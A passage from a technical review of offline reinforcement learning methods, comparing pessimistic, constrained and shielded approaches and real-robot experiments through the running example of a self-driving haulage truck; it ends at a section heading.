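In simulations with four networks, the return in MOReL's model never substantially exceeded the real return. An unpenalised policy often did well at first, then got worse after a few hundred rounds of training as it exploited errors in the model. On the 12 D4RL logs, MOReL averaged 64.4, compared with 36.6 for MOPO and 54.9 for CQL, another pessimistic method. But MOReL couldn't compensate for a poor log. Its return on the simulated ant was 3,663 with data from a half-trained policy but only 1,001 with data from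 random actions.

A recent variant, *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also ends the drive at a boundary, but sets all later rewards to 0 instead of −κ. This deters the policy only if continuing would earn more than 0. If the truck's rewards were all negative, such as penalties for fuel and time, the policy could gain by ending the drive as soon as possible.

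### Lowering Q-values directly

CQL, short for conservative Q-learning, needs no world model. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the Q-function to minimise the following sum:

α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ × average of (Q − target)²

The target is calculated much as in fitted Q iteration. The first part lowers the Q-values of actions that the policy favors and raises those of actions that the drivers took. If the policy and the drivers choose an action equally often, the two changes cancel.

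Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a large enough α, the average Q-value of the policy's actions in each recorded state is no higher than the policy's true value there. Individual Q-values can still be too high. The proof assumes that the drivers had some chance of taking every action in every recorded state, and it does not cover states outside the log.

CQL lowers the estimated value of an action more if the drivers rarely took it. In a one-step decision with unlimited data, it lowers the value of a policy that always brakes hard by α × (1/q − 1), where q is the fraction of the time the drivers braked hard in that state. The reduction is α if they did so half the time and 99α if they did so 1% of the time. In a million records of that state, 1% is 10,000 hard stops, which should be enough to predict the outcome well. Under the theory, α can be smaller as the data grow, but engineers have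 to choose it.

In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021) trained CQL on logs that mixed expert and random runs of two simulated machines. Each log had a million records. CQL's performance fell as the random share rose from 50% to 90%, although even the 90% random log contained 100,000 expert records. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to excessive caution and the imbalance in the data, but the smaller number of expert records could also explain part of it. To address the problem, they train more often on rare kinds of records and use a lower bound closer to the true value.

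### Using disagreement between Q-values

An ensemble can estimate Q-values instead of next states. The learner then scores each action by the ensemble's mean minus a multiple of its standard deviation, m(s, a) − kσ(s, a). *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) shows that taking the lowest of N estimates has nearly the same effect. For independent, normally distributed estimates, the equivalent k is about 0.6 with two networks, 1.5 with ten and 3 with 500. Taking the lowest of ten estimates therefore lowers the estimate by as much as picking the best of ten worthless actions inflated it.

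In An and colleagues' experiments, random actions received larger penalties than recorded ones throughout training, as intended. But the method needed as many as 500 networks for one hopper log. The researchers traced the problem to networks whose predictions were more similar than the data justified. Training makes the networks' Q-values similar for recorded actions. If the Q-values also rise or fall at the same rate as the action changes in some direction, they stay similar for unrecorded actions in that direction. For example, the truck's networks might give different Q-values for sharper steering but all predict that harder braking is better. The ensemble would then penalise the steering but not the braking.

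Their solution adds a training term that makes these rates of change differ between networks, and it needs only about a tenth as many networks. The resulting disagreement makes the policy more cautious about actions near the recorded ones, but it adds no information about what those actions would do.

### Staying near the recorded actions

A policy constraint limits how far the new policy may depart from the behaviour policy. BRAC, the method that nearly matched MOPO on the ant task, chooses the policy that maximises

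average Q − α × (difference between the policy and the behaviour policy)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a common measure of this difference. If the policy always takes an action that the drivers took 1% of the time, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. If the drivers never took the action, it is infinite. A related method, BEAR, tries to keep the policy within the range of recorded actions without matching how often each occurred. With either method, the truck can adopt the drivers' better habits, but it can't brake harder than any of them did, even on dry asphalt, where physics makes the result easy to predict.

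Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid estimating the value of unrecorded actions altogether. Their method, IQL, learns a value V(s) for each recorded state that lies close to the Q-value of the best action recorded there. It does so by minimising

average of w × (Q(s, a) − V(s))²

where w is τ if Q is above V and 1 − τ if it is below. At τ = 0.5, V is the ordinary average. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest Q-value among the recorded actions.

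Suppose that drivers braked normally nine times at a junction, with a Q-value of 5, and once took a better line, with a Q-value of 8. The state's value is 5.3 at τ = 0.5, 6.5 at τ = 0.9 and 7.75 at τ = 0.99. It never exceeds 8, even if an unrecorded action has a higher estimated Q-value. The Q-value of each earlier action is then trained towards its reward plus γ times the next state's value. This lets IQL combine the best parts of different drives, as in the roundabout example. Kostrikov and colleagues report large improvements on simulated mazes that require this.

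Finally, IQL trains the policy to copy recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β(Q − V)). With β = 1 and V = 6.5, the better line gets about 20 times the weight of normal braking, so the policy takes it 69% of the time instead of 10%. Because the policy is a neural network, it also outputs an action in states outside the log, where no part of the training tests that action.

### What each method treats as unknown

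| Method | What it treats as unknown | Typical loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO | States and actions with large predicted error, in proportion to u | Avoids useful actions whose outcomes vary by chance |
| MOReL | States and actions where disagreement exceeds a threshold | Can't pass briefly through unfamiliar situations |
| CQL | Actions the policy takes more often than the drivers did | Undervalues rare actions even when their outcomes are well documented |
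| Q-ensembles | Actions on whose value the networks disagree | Avoids good actions near the recorded ones if networks disagree by chance |
| Policy constraints | Actions the drivers seldom or never took | Stays close to the drivers, including their faults |
| IQL | All unrecorded actions, which it never evaluates | Can't discover an action better than the recorded ones |

MOPO and MOReL can penalise unfamiliar states, while the other methods train only on states in the log. Yu and colleagues count this as an advantage of world models. It helps when the policy's own actions lead to an unfamiliar state, as when the truck takes a bend too fast, but ice doesn't depend on what the truck does. The simulated drives start from recorded dry-road states, and a model trained on a dry-road log is unlikely to produce a frozen road. The policy may therefore never encounter ice in training or be penalised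 for it. To use u as a warning on a winter road, engineers would have to calculate it while the truck is driving.

### The dispute over conservatism

Most of these methods give up some average performance to avoid bad surprises. This trade-off is easiest to justify when nobody can correct the policy after its first mistake. A delivery robot can reverse out of a dead end, but a truck can't undo a rollover, and retraining the policy on data from the crash can only help prevent later ones. Unless the expected gain is very large, it makes sense to treat an action with an unknown outcome as a bad one.

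Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, argue that this rule is too broad. Their simplest example is a choice between two slot machines, repeated 100 times. The first pays out half the time and is the only one in the log. With a large enough penalty, the policy never tries the second machine. Their Bayesian alternative treats each model in an ensemble as a possible world and maximises the average return over all of them. The resulting policy takes earlier outcomes into account, so it can try the second machine briefly and then keep whichever pays better. Ten tries lose about 4 payouts if the second machine pays 10% of the time, while switching to it gains up to 40 if it pays 90%.

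This trade looks attractive because a failed attempt loses little. Suppose instead that an unlogged manoeuvre gains 40 if it is harmless and loses 1,000 if it causes a crash. A policy that maximises the average across the models will try it whenever fewer than about 3.8% of them predict a crash, so it would go ahead even if three models in an ensemble of 100 predicted one.

Ni and colleagues' algorithm, NEUBAY, uses 100 world models and no uncertainty penalty. It uses disagreement between the models only to decide when to stop a simulated drive. A drive ends when disagreement exceeds the highest level found on the log, and the learner then adds an estimate of the remaining value. Drives often last hundreds of steps, which limits overestimation because an error in the final estimate is multiplied by γ^H after H steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, 95% of the error remains after 5 steps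 but only 8% after 256.

On 12 D4RL logs for running machines, NEUBAY averaged 80.1, close to the 83.6 of VIPO, the best conservative method in the comparison. These scores aren't comparable with MOReL's 64.4, because scores in this comparison don't match those in the 2020 papers. NEUBAY did much worse in simulated mazes, where it scored 28.8 against 64.9 for the best competing method that uses a world model. Adding a small penalty to NEUBAY made little difference to its average on the 12 running logs, but a heavy one reduced it to 57.4. The effect of a penalty varied widely between logs. On one hopper log, a well-chosen penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, while in the mazes even the smallest penalty tested cut the average over four tasks from 43.2 to 5.0.

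The type of log explains part of this pattern. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 poor-quality logs, 5 of 7 logs with reasonable quality and moderate variety, and only 3 of 15 logs with reasonable quality but little variety. The truck's log is of this last type, because it records a year of competent, repetitive driving. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest bringing penalties back where safety is critical.

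Tuning is also an obstacle for both sides. Ni and colleagues chose two of NEUBAY's settings for each log by running trained policies in the real test environment, as is common in the field. Benechehab and colleagues also note that offline algorithms still receive a budget for online evaluation. Choosing λ or any other setting this way for the truck would require live trials.

Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) note in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that developers increasingly continue to train a policy, or let it adapt, after the offline stage. They argue that the offline policy should then be a starting point that can still learn, with memory, some tendency to explore, and the ability to correct itself. Heavy conservatism hinders this learning, because a policy that almost never takes unlogged actions almost never learns which of them are good. A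 policy can also adapt without retraining. One with memory can change what it does during a single drive as it receives new observations, and one with a world model can replan.

Their paper accepts that unrestrained value estimates become too high and that conservatism suits high-stakes uses. It allows for "moderate conservatism" and for adaptive policies that remain risk-averse. It also acknowledges that current benchmarks rarely measure whether a policy improves after the offline stage. The evidence for adaptation so far comes mostly from problems like the slot machines and from modified simulations, where a failed experiment does little harm. The paper therefore offers little reason to drop the penalty for a policy that the company releases unchanged.

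On a cold morning, the truck could find out how well its tyres grip, at little risk, by braking lightly on an empty, straight road. If they grip poorly, a policy with memory could then leave a longer gap. But the policy can learn to do this only if some of the models it practises in include slippery roads. If engineers train all 100 models on the dry-road log, the models may all predict good grip, and then neither a penalty nor a Bayesian average gives the policy any reason to test the grip. To give it a reason, the company would have to add slippery roads to the models from outside the log.

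## Guarantees about harm rather than average reward

Penalising uncertain actions can give engineers a lower bound on a policy's average return. The haulage company also needs to know how often its truck will crash, which is hard to infer from the average return.

### Averages that hide accidents

Suppose policy A earns 10 on every trip. Policy B earns 11 on most trips, but on one trip in 1,000 it crashes and loses 500. Policy C drives faster, so it earns 16 on most trips, but it crashes and loses 500 on one trip in 100.

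| Policy | Crashes per 1,000 trips | Average return | Average of the worst 1% of trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10.0 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 10.5 | −40 |
| C | 10 | 10.8 | −500 |

A learner that maximises average return ranks C above B, and B above A. A guarantee that the average is at least 10 holds for all three, so the company can't use it to tell whether to expect no crashes or ten in every 1,000 trips.

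The guarantee does limit crashes if the reward for a trip has a known maximum. With a maximum of 16, an average of at least 10 means that at most 1.2% of trips end in a crash. To reduce that limit to one trip in a million, the guaranteed average would have to be within about 0.0005 of the maximum. An uncertainty penalty totaling 1 over a trip would be nearly 2,000 times too large.

Engineers could increase the penalty for a crash. With a penalty of 1,000, A would score higher than B, but a policy that earned a reward of 12 and crashed as often as B would score higher than A. A larger penalty therefore does not limit how often the chosen policy can crash.

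More data doesn't help either, because pessimism penalises uncertainty caused by a lack of data, and none remains once the company knows B's crash rate exactly. Rigter (2022) notes in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that even methods that prepare for the worst plausible model of the world still average over chance outcomes within that model. One alternative is to maximise the average reward over the worst 1% of trips, which ranks the three policies in the opposite order. But a log of careful driving contains few of the trips that this measure depends on.

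### A separate cost with a limit

Constrained offline learning records harm as a cost separate from reward, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The learner searches for the policy with the highest average return among those that keep the average total cost below a limit and stay close to the recorded actions. It estimates future cost from the log the same way it estimates future reward, using a Q-value computed from costs instead of rewards.

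A limit of one crash per 10,000 trips rules out policy B but allows a policy that drives like A on 90% of trips and like B on the other 10%. This mixture has a higher return than A, so maximising return under a limit on average harm tends to produce a policy that causes as much harm as the limit allows.

Some recent methods check whether the machine can still avoid harm. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call a state feasible if some policy starting there could avoid every future violation. A truck travelling at 25 metres per second, 30 metres behind a stationary queue, has not hit anything yet, but if it can brake at 7 m/s², its state is infeasible because it needs 45 metres to stop. Their method, FOCAL, estimates the worst future violation for each state and action. It trains the policy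 to increase reward in feasible states and reduce violations in infeasible ones. In operation, it generates several candidate actions, discards those with a predicted violation, and takes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward.

*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) finds such states by working backwards. Its method, MoViL, starts with all states that are safe now, keeps only those from which some action leads to a state in the set, and repeats this step. After k rounds, the remaining states are those from which the machine can stay safe for at least k more steps. In practice, neural networks learn these sets from the log. Two more networks each estimate the chance that a given action keeps the machine inside the final set. A cloned policy proposes an action, and the machine carries it out if the lower of the two estimates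 is at least 99%.

Both groups tested their methods on nine tasks in the driving simulator MetaDrive, where collisions and leaving the road incur costs. FOCAL averaged about 3.5 units of cost per drive, or 70% of its limit of 5, compared with about 16 for behaviour cloning. MoViL averaged about 0.3 units, or 3% of its limit of 10.

These figures are average costs, not the share of drives with a violation. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's criterion doesn't require every state to satisfy the constraint. The samples are also small, with 60 drives per task. A policy that crashed on 5% of its drives would still have about a 4.6% chance of completing 60 without a crash, so even if MoViL had no violations on a task, that wouldn't guarantee that it never crashes.

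### Logs without crashes

These methods learn to predict harm from recorded examples, but the truck's log contains no crashes. Every recorded cost is 0, so the network learns to predict almost no future cost for any action, including full braking on ice. Every policy then appears to satisfy the limit, and the constraint has no effect.

In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this problem by deleting the unsafe data from the logs of 17 simulated robot tasks. FISOR, an earlier method that also estimates feasible states, then exceeded the cost limit on every task. Its average cost was 10.7 times the limit, compared with 4.4 times for behaviour cloning. Because the logs contained no violations to learn from, FISOR's reward-seeking policy moved into states the logs did not cover.

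Their remedy, PROCO, gets the missing signal from a written description of the safety constraint, which a language model turns into a program that labels states as unsafe, with some extra margin. A world model learned from the log then simulates drives, and the program labels any violations in them. With PROCO, FISOR met the limit on 15 of the 17 tasks and its average cost fell to 0.6 times the limit, but its average reward score also fell, from 0.50 to 0.14. The logs still contained some violations because the researchers kept 100 unsafe samples per task to check the program.

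For the truck, the rule "do not hit another vehicle" is easy to write, but it only identifies collisions. If the world model wrongly predicts a short stopping distance on ice, the simulated drives may contain no collisions for the program to label. A more useful rule would include some physics, such as an assumed friction coefficient of 0.1 near freezing, which increases the stopping distance at 25 metres per second to about 320 metres.

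Engineers could also use near misses to define a cost, assigning 1 whenever the truck comes within two seconds of hitting the vehicle ahead, as calculated from the log. *OSIL* (2026) instead infers a cost from whole runs marked as undesirable, then trains a policy that copies high-reward runs while reducing this cost. The company's safety staff could mark drives that include tailgating, for example. Either approach would teach the truck to keep a longer gap on dry roads, but neither would show how long the gap must be on ice.

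### Changing only well-documented decisions

Safe policy improvement judges a new policy against the drivers in the log. The SPIBB method, from *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017), departs from the behaviour policy only where the log has enough records of an action in a given state. For rarer actions, it copies the behaviour policy's probabilities.

Suppose drivers at a junction brake early 70% of the time, normally 25% and hard 5%, and only hard braking has too few records. The new policy still brakes hard 5% of the time. It shifts the remaining probability to early or normal braking, whichever has the higher estimated Q-value. At a chosen confidence level, such as 95%, its average return is at most a small amount ζ below the drivers'. Requiring more records per action makes ζ smaller but leaves fewer decisions that the policy can improve.

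A looser version may choose rare actions less often than the drivers did, but not more often. According to *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022), this version performed better than the strict one in benchmarks but has no guarantee. One reason for caution is that rare actions can be important. A policy that stops braking hard because the log has few examples of it may lose the drivers' response to emergencies.

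The guarantee still concerns average return, so policy B counts as an improvement if the drivers behave like policy A. The guarantee also assumes that the behaviour policy is known, but a company has only a record of what its drivers did. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) therefore estimates the behaviour policy from the log. In one version, the estimated probability of an action in a given state is the share of the time the drivers took that action there. If a state does not appear in the log, all actions are treated as equally likely, so a truck with no logged driving on ice would choose its braking there at random.

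### Shields built from data

A shield is a separate check that blocks unsafe actions before the machine carries them out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) found in its experiments that the only learners that never broke the safety rule had a shield. Gradually switching the shield off during training let some violations return. Shields usually require a model of everything relevant to safety, and the company doesn't have one.

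Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build the shield from the log and combine it with SPIBB. They assume that engineers know which states are unsafe, which states count as reaching the goal, and which transitions between states are possible. The log supplies the probabilities. If it has N records of an action in a state, each estimated transition probability has a margin of

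η = √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

where δ is the allowed chance that the true probability lies outside the margin. To be 90% confident about 1,000 transitions at once, engineers would set δ to 0.0001. The margin is then about 0.22 with 100 records and 0.02 with 10,000. A margin of 0.001 would take about 5 million records of one action in one state. Tighter statistical methods exist. If the log shows no failures, for example, about 9,200 records are enough to bound the failure probability at 0.001.

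The program then works backwards from the goal, using the least favourable probabilities within the margins. It calculates each action's worst-case probability of reaching the goal without passing through an unsafe state, assuming the machine acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield blocks any action whose chance of failure could exceed a threshold. SPIBB chooses among the remaining actions, and the shield also removes blocked actions from the behaviour policy that SPIBB copies.

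The threshold does not limit the risk of a whole trip, because the shield does not count risks already taken. Galesloot and colleagues set the threshold at 20% in three of their four test problems. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of causing a crash, but a completely safe continuation is available if it doesn't. The shield allows this action because 10% is below 20%. A policy that takes ten such actions in a row has about a 65% chance of crashing.

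The test problems were small simulations with no real robots or vehicles: randomly generated decision problems, a boat near a waterfall, a slippery grid with holes, and a maze with two moving ghosts. The researchers repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The shielded methods generally earned more reward than the same methods without a shield when there was little data, and a similar amount when there was plenty. In the maze, the worst 1% of shielded policies earned more reward than the average unshielded one.

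That comparison is only indirect evidence about accidents, because each policy's score is an average return. Galesloot and colleagues infer safety mainly from scores above zero, since unsafe states carry negative rewards. But policy B also scores above zero, so accident rates would be a better test.

The shield ignores the risk that the truck brakes and then slides unless engineers list this as a possible transition. Even if they do, the log has no records to narrow its probability, so the shield may rate every way of braking on ice as unacceptable. When no action meets the threshold, the method allows those that come closest, but here the data give no reason to prefer one to another.

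### Safe behavior from wrong rewards

Pessimistic learners sometimes behave safely without any cost signal. *Survival Instinct* trained them on simulated robot data after replacing every reward with zero, a random number or the negative of the true reward. In one log, a one-legged hopper stayed upright for an average of 457 steps out of a possible 1,000. After training on this log with any of the three wrong rewards, a learner called ATAC kept the hopper upright for almost all 1,000 steps, compared with only 840 after training with the true reward.

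*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* attributes this result to a hidden constraint. Pessimism gives low value to anything outside the data, so the learner looks for a policy that can stay inside the data for a long time. Recording stopped when the hopper fell, and the researchers removed the falls themselves from the log, so the policy could stay inside the data only by keeping the hopper upright. Behaviour cloning doesn't account for where an action leads, so it can copy an action that was common in the log even if that action led to the end of a recording.

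The safety theorem requires a log that covers only safe states, a safe policy that can stay within them, and a sufficiently pessimistic learner. Getting a good return from wrong rewards also requires every policy that can stay inside the data to perform well at the real task. Logs from many different policies often break this condition because they offer many ways to stay inside the data, some of which perform poorly. The robustness to wrong rewards also largely disappeared for the simulated half-cheetah, whose recordings were nearly all the same length however well it ran. Some popular methods were less reliable. On one log from a two-legged walker, CQL with zero rewards stayed upright for 105 steps, compared with 895 for behaviour cloning.

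The researchers also removed all unsafe records from a set of safety tasks and trained ATAC on the rest. On eight tasks with a simple point robot, it met the cost limit on five. It exceeded the limit on one navigation task and on both circling tasks, where its costs were 2.8 and 4.5 times the limit. FISOR failed all 17 of its tasks without unsafe data, but under a stricter limit. Xue and colleagues allowed 10 units per run, whereas ATAC's effective limit was about 34. With a limit of 10, ATAC would have failed all eight tasks.

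The truck's log contains only safe driving, so pessimistic learning favors ordinary speeds and gaps between vehicles on dry roads. Once the road freezes, every action takes the truck outside the logged data, so the theorem no longer applies.

### Stopping or handing over

Neither FOCAL nor MoViL falls back on stopping or handing over to a person when the policy is uncertain. If no candidate action passes its check, FOCAL takes the one with the lowest predicted violation. MoViL compares the cloned policy's action with nine random variations on it and chooses the one with the lowest predicted cost. If the cloned policy's action is to maintain speed, a full stop may not be among the ten options.

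A fallback can also do harm when used too often. Wang and Zhang tested a version of MoViL that always chose the action with the lowest predicted cost. On eight simulated robot tasks, its actual cost was higher than that of the full method, which chose the lowest-predicted-cost action only when the cloned action failed the check.

Stopping suits a slow delivery robot on an empty pavement, but a truck that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle. A car following at 30 metres per second needs about 110 metres to stop if its driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s². Fog or glare that makes the policy uncertain enough to stop the truck may also prevent the driver behind from seeing it in time. If the truck stops without cause on one trip in 100, and one such stop in 1,000 leads to a collision, false alarms alone cause an average of one collision per 100,000 trips. The log also doesn't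 cover stopping on ice.

Handing control to a person takes time. If a driver in the cab needs five seconds to understand the situation, a truck at 25 metres per second travels 125 metres before the driver takes over. A remote operator also has to wait for the video and can't feel the tyres slip. Neither can help if the truck is already too close to the queue to stop.

A walking robot may have even less time. If it freezes in mid-step, its body tips over the standing foot like an upside-down pendulum. If its center of mass is 0.9 metres above the ground and starts 5 centimetres ahead of the foot, it will be about 18 centimetres ahead after 0.6 seconds. The robot usually has to finish the step before it can stand still, and cutting power to the motors would make it collapse.

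Engineers therefore have to plan the fallback as a manoeuvre and check in advance that it remains possible. For the truck, the goal could be to park on the hard shoulder or at the next exit, and the backward calculation used to build a shield could show which states still allow this. The policy would then slow the truck gently as the temperature approached freezing, while the tyres still gripped. With a friction coefficient of 0.1, slowing from 25 to 10 metres per second cuts the stopping distance from 320 metres to 51.

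## Experiments that trained on logs and then ran the policy

Researchers have tested most of the methods described so far only in simulation. A few groups have trained a policy on logs and then let it control a walking robot, a robot arm or a full-size truck. Their experiments test whether an uncertainty penalty or a similar safeguard still works with real motors, sensors and delays. They also give some idea of how long the policy must run on the real machine to find settings that work.

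### A walking robot

In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) applied MOPO's penalty to ANYmal D, a four-legged robot that has to walk at a commanded speed and turning rate. Their world model, RWM-U (called RWM-O in the first version), takes the robot's last 32 states and commands, which cover 0.64 seconds, and predicts the next state, then uses that prediction as input for the following step. Five output networks, all fed by one shared network, each make a prediction, and the variance between the predictions is used as the estimated error u. The policy trains on 4,096 simulated robots at once, each walking for 100 steps (two seconds) before every update.

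The result depended heavily on the penalty weight λ. At 0.5 or less, the policy earned high rewards inside the world model, but when Li and colleagues ran it, the robot had unintended collisions or failed to walk. At 2.0 or more, the robot stood still or made small, ineffective movements. At 1.0, it walked well. They saw the same pattern on real robots with weights of 0.2, 1.0 and 2.0.

The usable range is therefore narrow, and simulated reward is a poor way to find it, because a policy that exploits errors in the world model also earns a high reward. Comparing the weights required running the policies. A failed run at λ = 0.2 could kill someone if the policy were driving the truck, while with a walking robot it may only damage the robot.

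The real data came from a walking controller trained earlier in a simulator. A program drew random speed commands for the controller and predicted where each would take the robot. If that point lay outside a rectangular safety boundary, the program drew another command, and after several failed draws it sent the robot back towards the middle. Li and colleagues round the total from about an hour of walking to 200,000 transitions (at 50 a second, an hour gives 180,000). They mixed these with simulated transitions saved at various stages of a policy's training, so the simulated part included clumsy early attempts.

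The table gives their scores on the real ANYmal, normalised so that higher is better.

| Simulated transitions | Real transitions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 ± 0.02 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 ± 0.04 |
| Controller that collected the data | | 0.79 ± 0.02 |
| Policy trained by trial and error in a tuned simulator | | 0.88 ± 0.01 |

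A policy trained on the best mixture clearly outperformed the controller that collected the data. Its lead over the policy from the tuned simulator is less certain, because the two ranges overlap and 0.91 is the best result from four mixtures the team tried on the robot.

The score rose with 200,000 real transitions but fell sharply as the share of real data grew further. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of variety, since the real recordings contain few risky movements or failures for a world model to learn from. However, every mixture has a million transitions, so each extra real transition replaced a simulated one, and the cause could be too little simulated data rather than too much real data. The amounts are also puzzling, because 600,000 transitions would take more than three hours to record at 50 a second, while the appendix describes about one hour in total.

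Either explanation is bad news for the haulage company, because its log consists entirely of real, competent driving. ANYmal's score fell when its training data moved in that direction, and none of the published mixtures used real data alone.

In an appendix to the first version, Li and colleagues describe the uncertainty penalty alone as "insufficient for fully stable policy learning". The real recordings lacked labels for when each foot touched the ground, which the training program needed to calculate rewards. Without these labels, the rewards were noisy and training became unstable, so they added simulated data, which include the labels. On its project page, ETH Zurich describes the method as "relying primarily on offline data". The policy did learn from a fixed dataset, but much of that dataset came from another policy's trial and error in a simulator.

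The latest version adds a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. In simulation, Li and colleagues trained policies for the G1, ANYmal and a robot arm on four types of log: random movement, a half-trained policy, an expert, and a mixture. Their penalised method outperformed CQL and unpenalised versions of the same method, and its advantage was largest in walking. They also tested the physical G1 and report that, as the penalty weight increased, it showed the same progression from unstable walking to good walking to almost no movement. They give no hardware score for the G1, so readers can't tell how often it fell or how its policy compares with other controllers.

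### An independent audit of the world model

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) rebuilt the ANYmal world model and examined the version the ETH team released. All of Singh's tests ran in simulation, with a hand-built physics model of the robot in place of hardware. They show in more detail how the penalty can fail.

Predictions on which the five networks disagreed more tended to have larger errors. After 100 simulated steps, the rank correlation between the disagreement and the actual error was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the disagreement was much smaller than the errors. If it were an accurate standard deviation, about 68% of outcomes would fall within that distance of the prediction, but only 4.6% did. To cover 68%, Singh had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 for predictions one step ahead and by 31 at 100 steps.

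A larger λ can compensate for an estimate that is always too small by the same factor, but this factor grows almost fivefold during each simulated run. Any single weight therefore makes the penalty too heavy at the start, too light at the end, or both. MOPO's lower bound on real return also requires u never to be smaller than the error, which is far from true here.

Singh traced part of the problem to the networks' design. The five networks share 89% of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Five separately trained models were twice as well calibrated at 100 steps, though still far too confident. The released program also feeds the average prediction back to all five networks at every step, which keeps their simulated runs from diverging. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, coverage rose from 4.6% to 33%.

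The released recording is also a good small-scale model of the truck's log, with 200 seconds of simulated walking and no falls. Singh trained world models on it that predicted held-out walking accurately, then trained policies inside three of them. At most 0.2% of the policies' runs in the world models ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 test runs in the physics simulation. Because the world models had learned from a recording without falls, they rarely predicted one. Even when given the true motion leading up to a fall, they predicted a fall within the next 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases.

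Those three models had no uncertainty penalty. With a five-network uncertainty penalty and the same recording, one policy stood still and another fell in every run. The recording is about 0.1% of the size of the ETH team's six million transitions, so the lack of data may have contributed to these results as much as the lack of falls in the recording.

Singh then generated six million transitions in the physics simulation, including heavy noise and random movement. World models trained on them still did not produce a walking policy. In one, the policy learned to end each simulated run after a single step, because the penalty for disagreement outweighed the reward for walking. A driving policy can fail in the same way when ending a drive is penalized less than continuing it. Singh attributes some of these results to two mistakes in the training setup, one of which was a training run that covered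 only about a tenth of the data. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a well-trained model of this size would fail.

The truck's equivalent of the fall is a jackknife, in which the trailer swings round towards the cab. A world model trained on a year of uneventful driving might predict ordinary braking to within centimetres but never predict a jackknife, so a policy could train in it for millions of simulated kilometres without encountering one.

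### Maneuvers that don't fit the traffic

Other vehicles create a gap in the data that ANYmal didn't face. The truck's drivers often pulled out to overtake, but rarely when a car was about to pass them. A method that checks only the truck's own actions would treat overtaking as well supported even then. Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, call this problem interaction distribution shift. Their method, the interaction-constrained drive policy (ICDP), adds a penalty for it.

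Let s be the traffic scene, e the path that the truck took in the log, a the paths that the surrounding vehicles took, and ê a different path that the new policy proposes. The probabilities p describe how often such paths occur in the data. The loss of support from replacing e with ê then has two parts:

ln [p(e, a | s) / p(ê, a | s)] = ln [p(e | s) / p(ê | s)] + ln [p(a | s, e) / p(a | s, ê)]

The equation is exact because the probability of two events together is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. The first term on the right is the loss of support for the truck's path by itself. The second is the interaction shift, which is large when the other vehicles' recorded behavior would be unusual alongside the proposed path.

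For example, suppose that in the logs of a certain scene, the truck stayed in its lane 80% of the time and pulled out 20% of the time. A car passed closely on the left in 30% of the cases where the truck stayed in its lane, but in only 0.1% of those where it pulled out. In one record, the truck stayed in its lane while a car passed, and the policy proposes pulling out instead. The first term is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, and the second is ln(0.3/0.001), or about 5.7. A constraint on the truck's own path would include only the first term, even though pulling out while a car passes is 1,200 times rarer in the data than staying in the lane while a car passes.

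Nobody can count such frequencies directly, because paths are continuous and every scene differs. Selim and colleagues instead train two classifiers. One receives the paths of the truck and the surrounding vehicles, and learns to distinguish recorded combinations from ones in which the policy's proposal replaces the truck's path. The other does the same with the truck's path alone. Let ν(e | s) be the probability that the policy proposes path e. With unlimited data and equal numbers of real and substituted examples, the two classifiers' scores would be:

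score for both = ln [p(e, a | s) / (ν(e | s) × p(a | s))]

score for the truck alone = ln [p(e | s) / ν(e | s)]

Subtracting the second from the first cancels ν and leaves ln [p(a | s, e) / p(a | s)]. Taking this difference for the recorded path and subtracting the same difference for the proposed path also cancels p(a | s), which gives the interaction shift. Real classifiers only approximate these scores, and they have to extrapolate when a proposed maneuver is unlike anything in the log, as a Q-network does.

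ICDP trains the policy to maximise a pessimistic Q-value, the mean of five estimates minus their standard deviation. It subtracts a separate penalty for each of the two losses of support, and a third term keeps the policy close to the recorded driving. The surrounding vehicles keep their recorded paths during training, so ICDP needs no model of how they would react, but it also can't distinguish a car that would have braked for the truck from one that would have hit it. In the example, the 0.1% mostly reflects the drivers' habit of waiting for a clear lane. If the log came from drivers who regularly forced their way in, ICDP would treat forcing in as well-supported behaviour.

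### ICDP's scores and its truck runs

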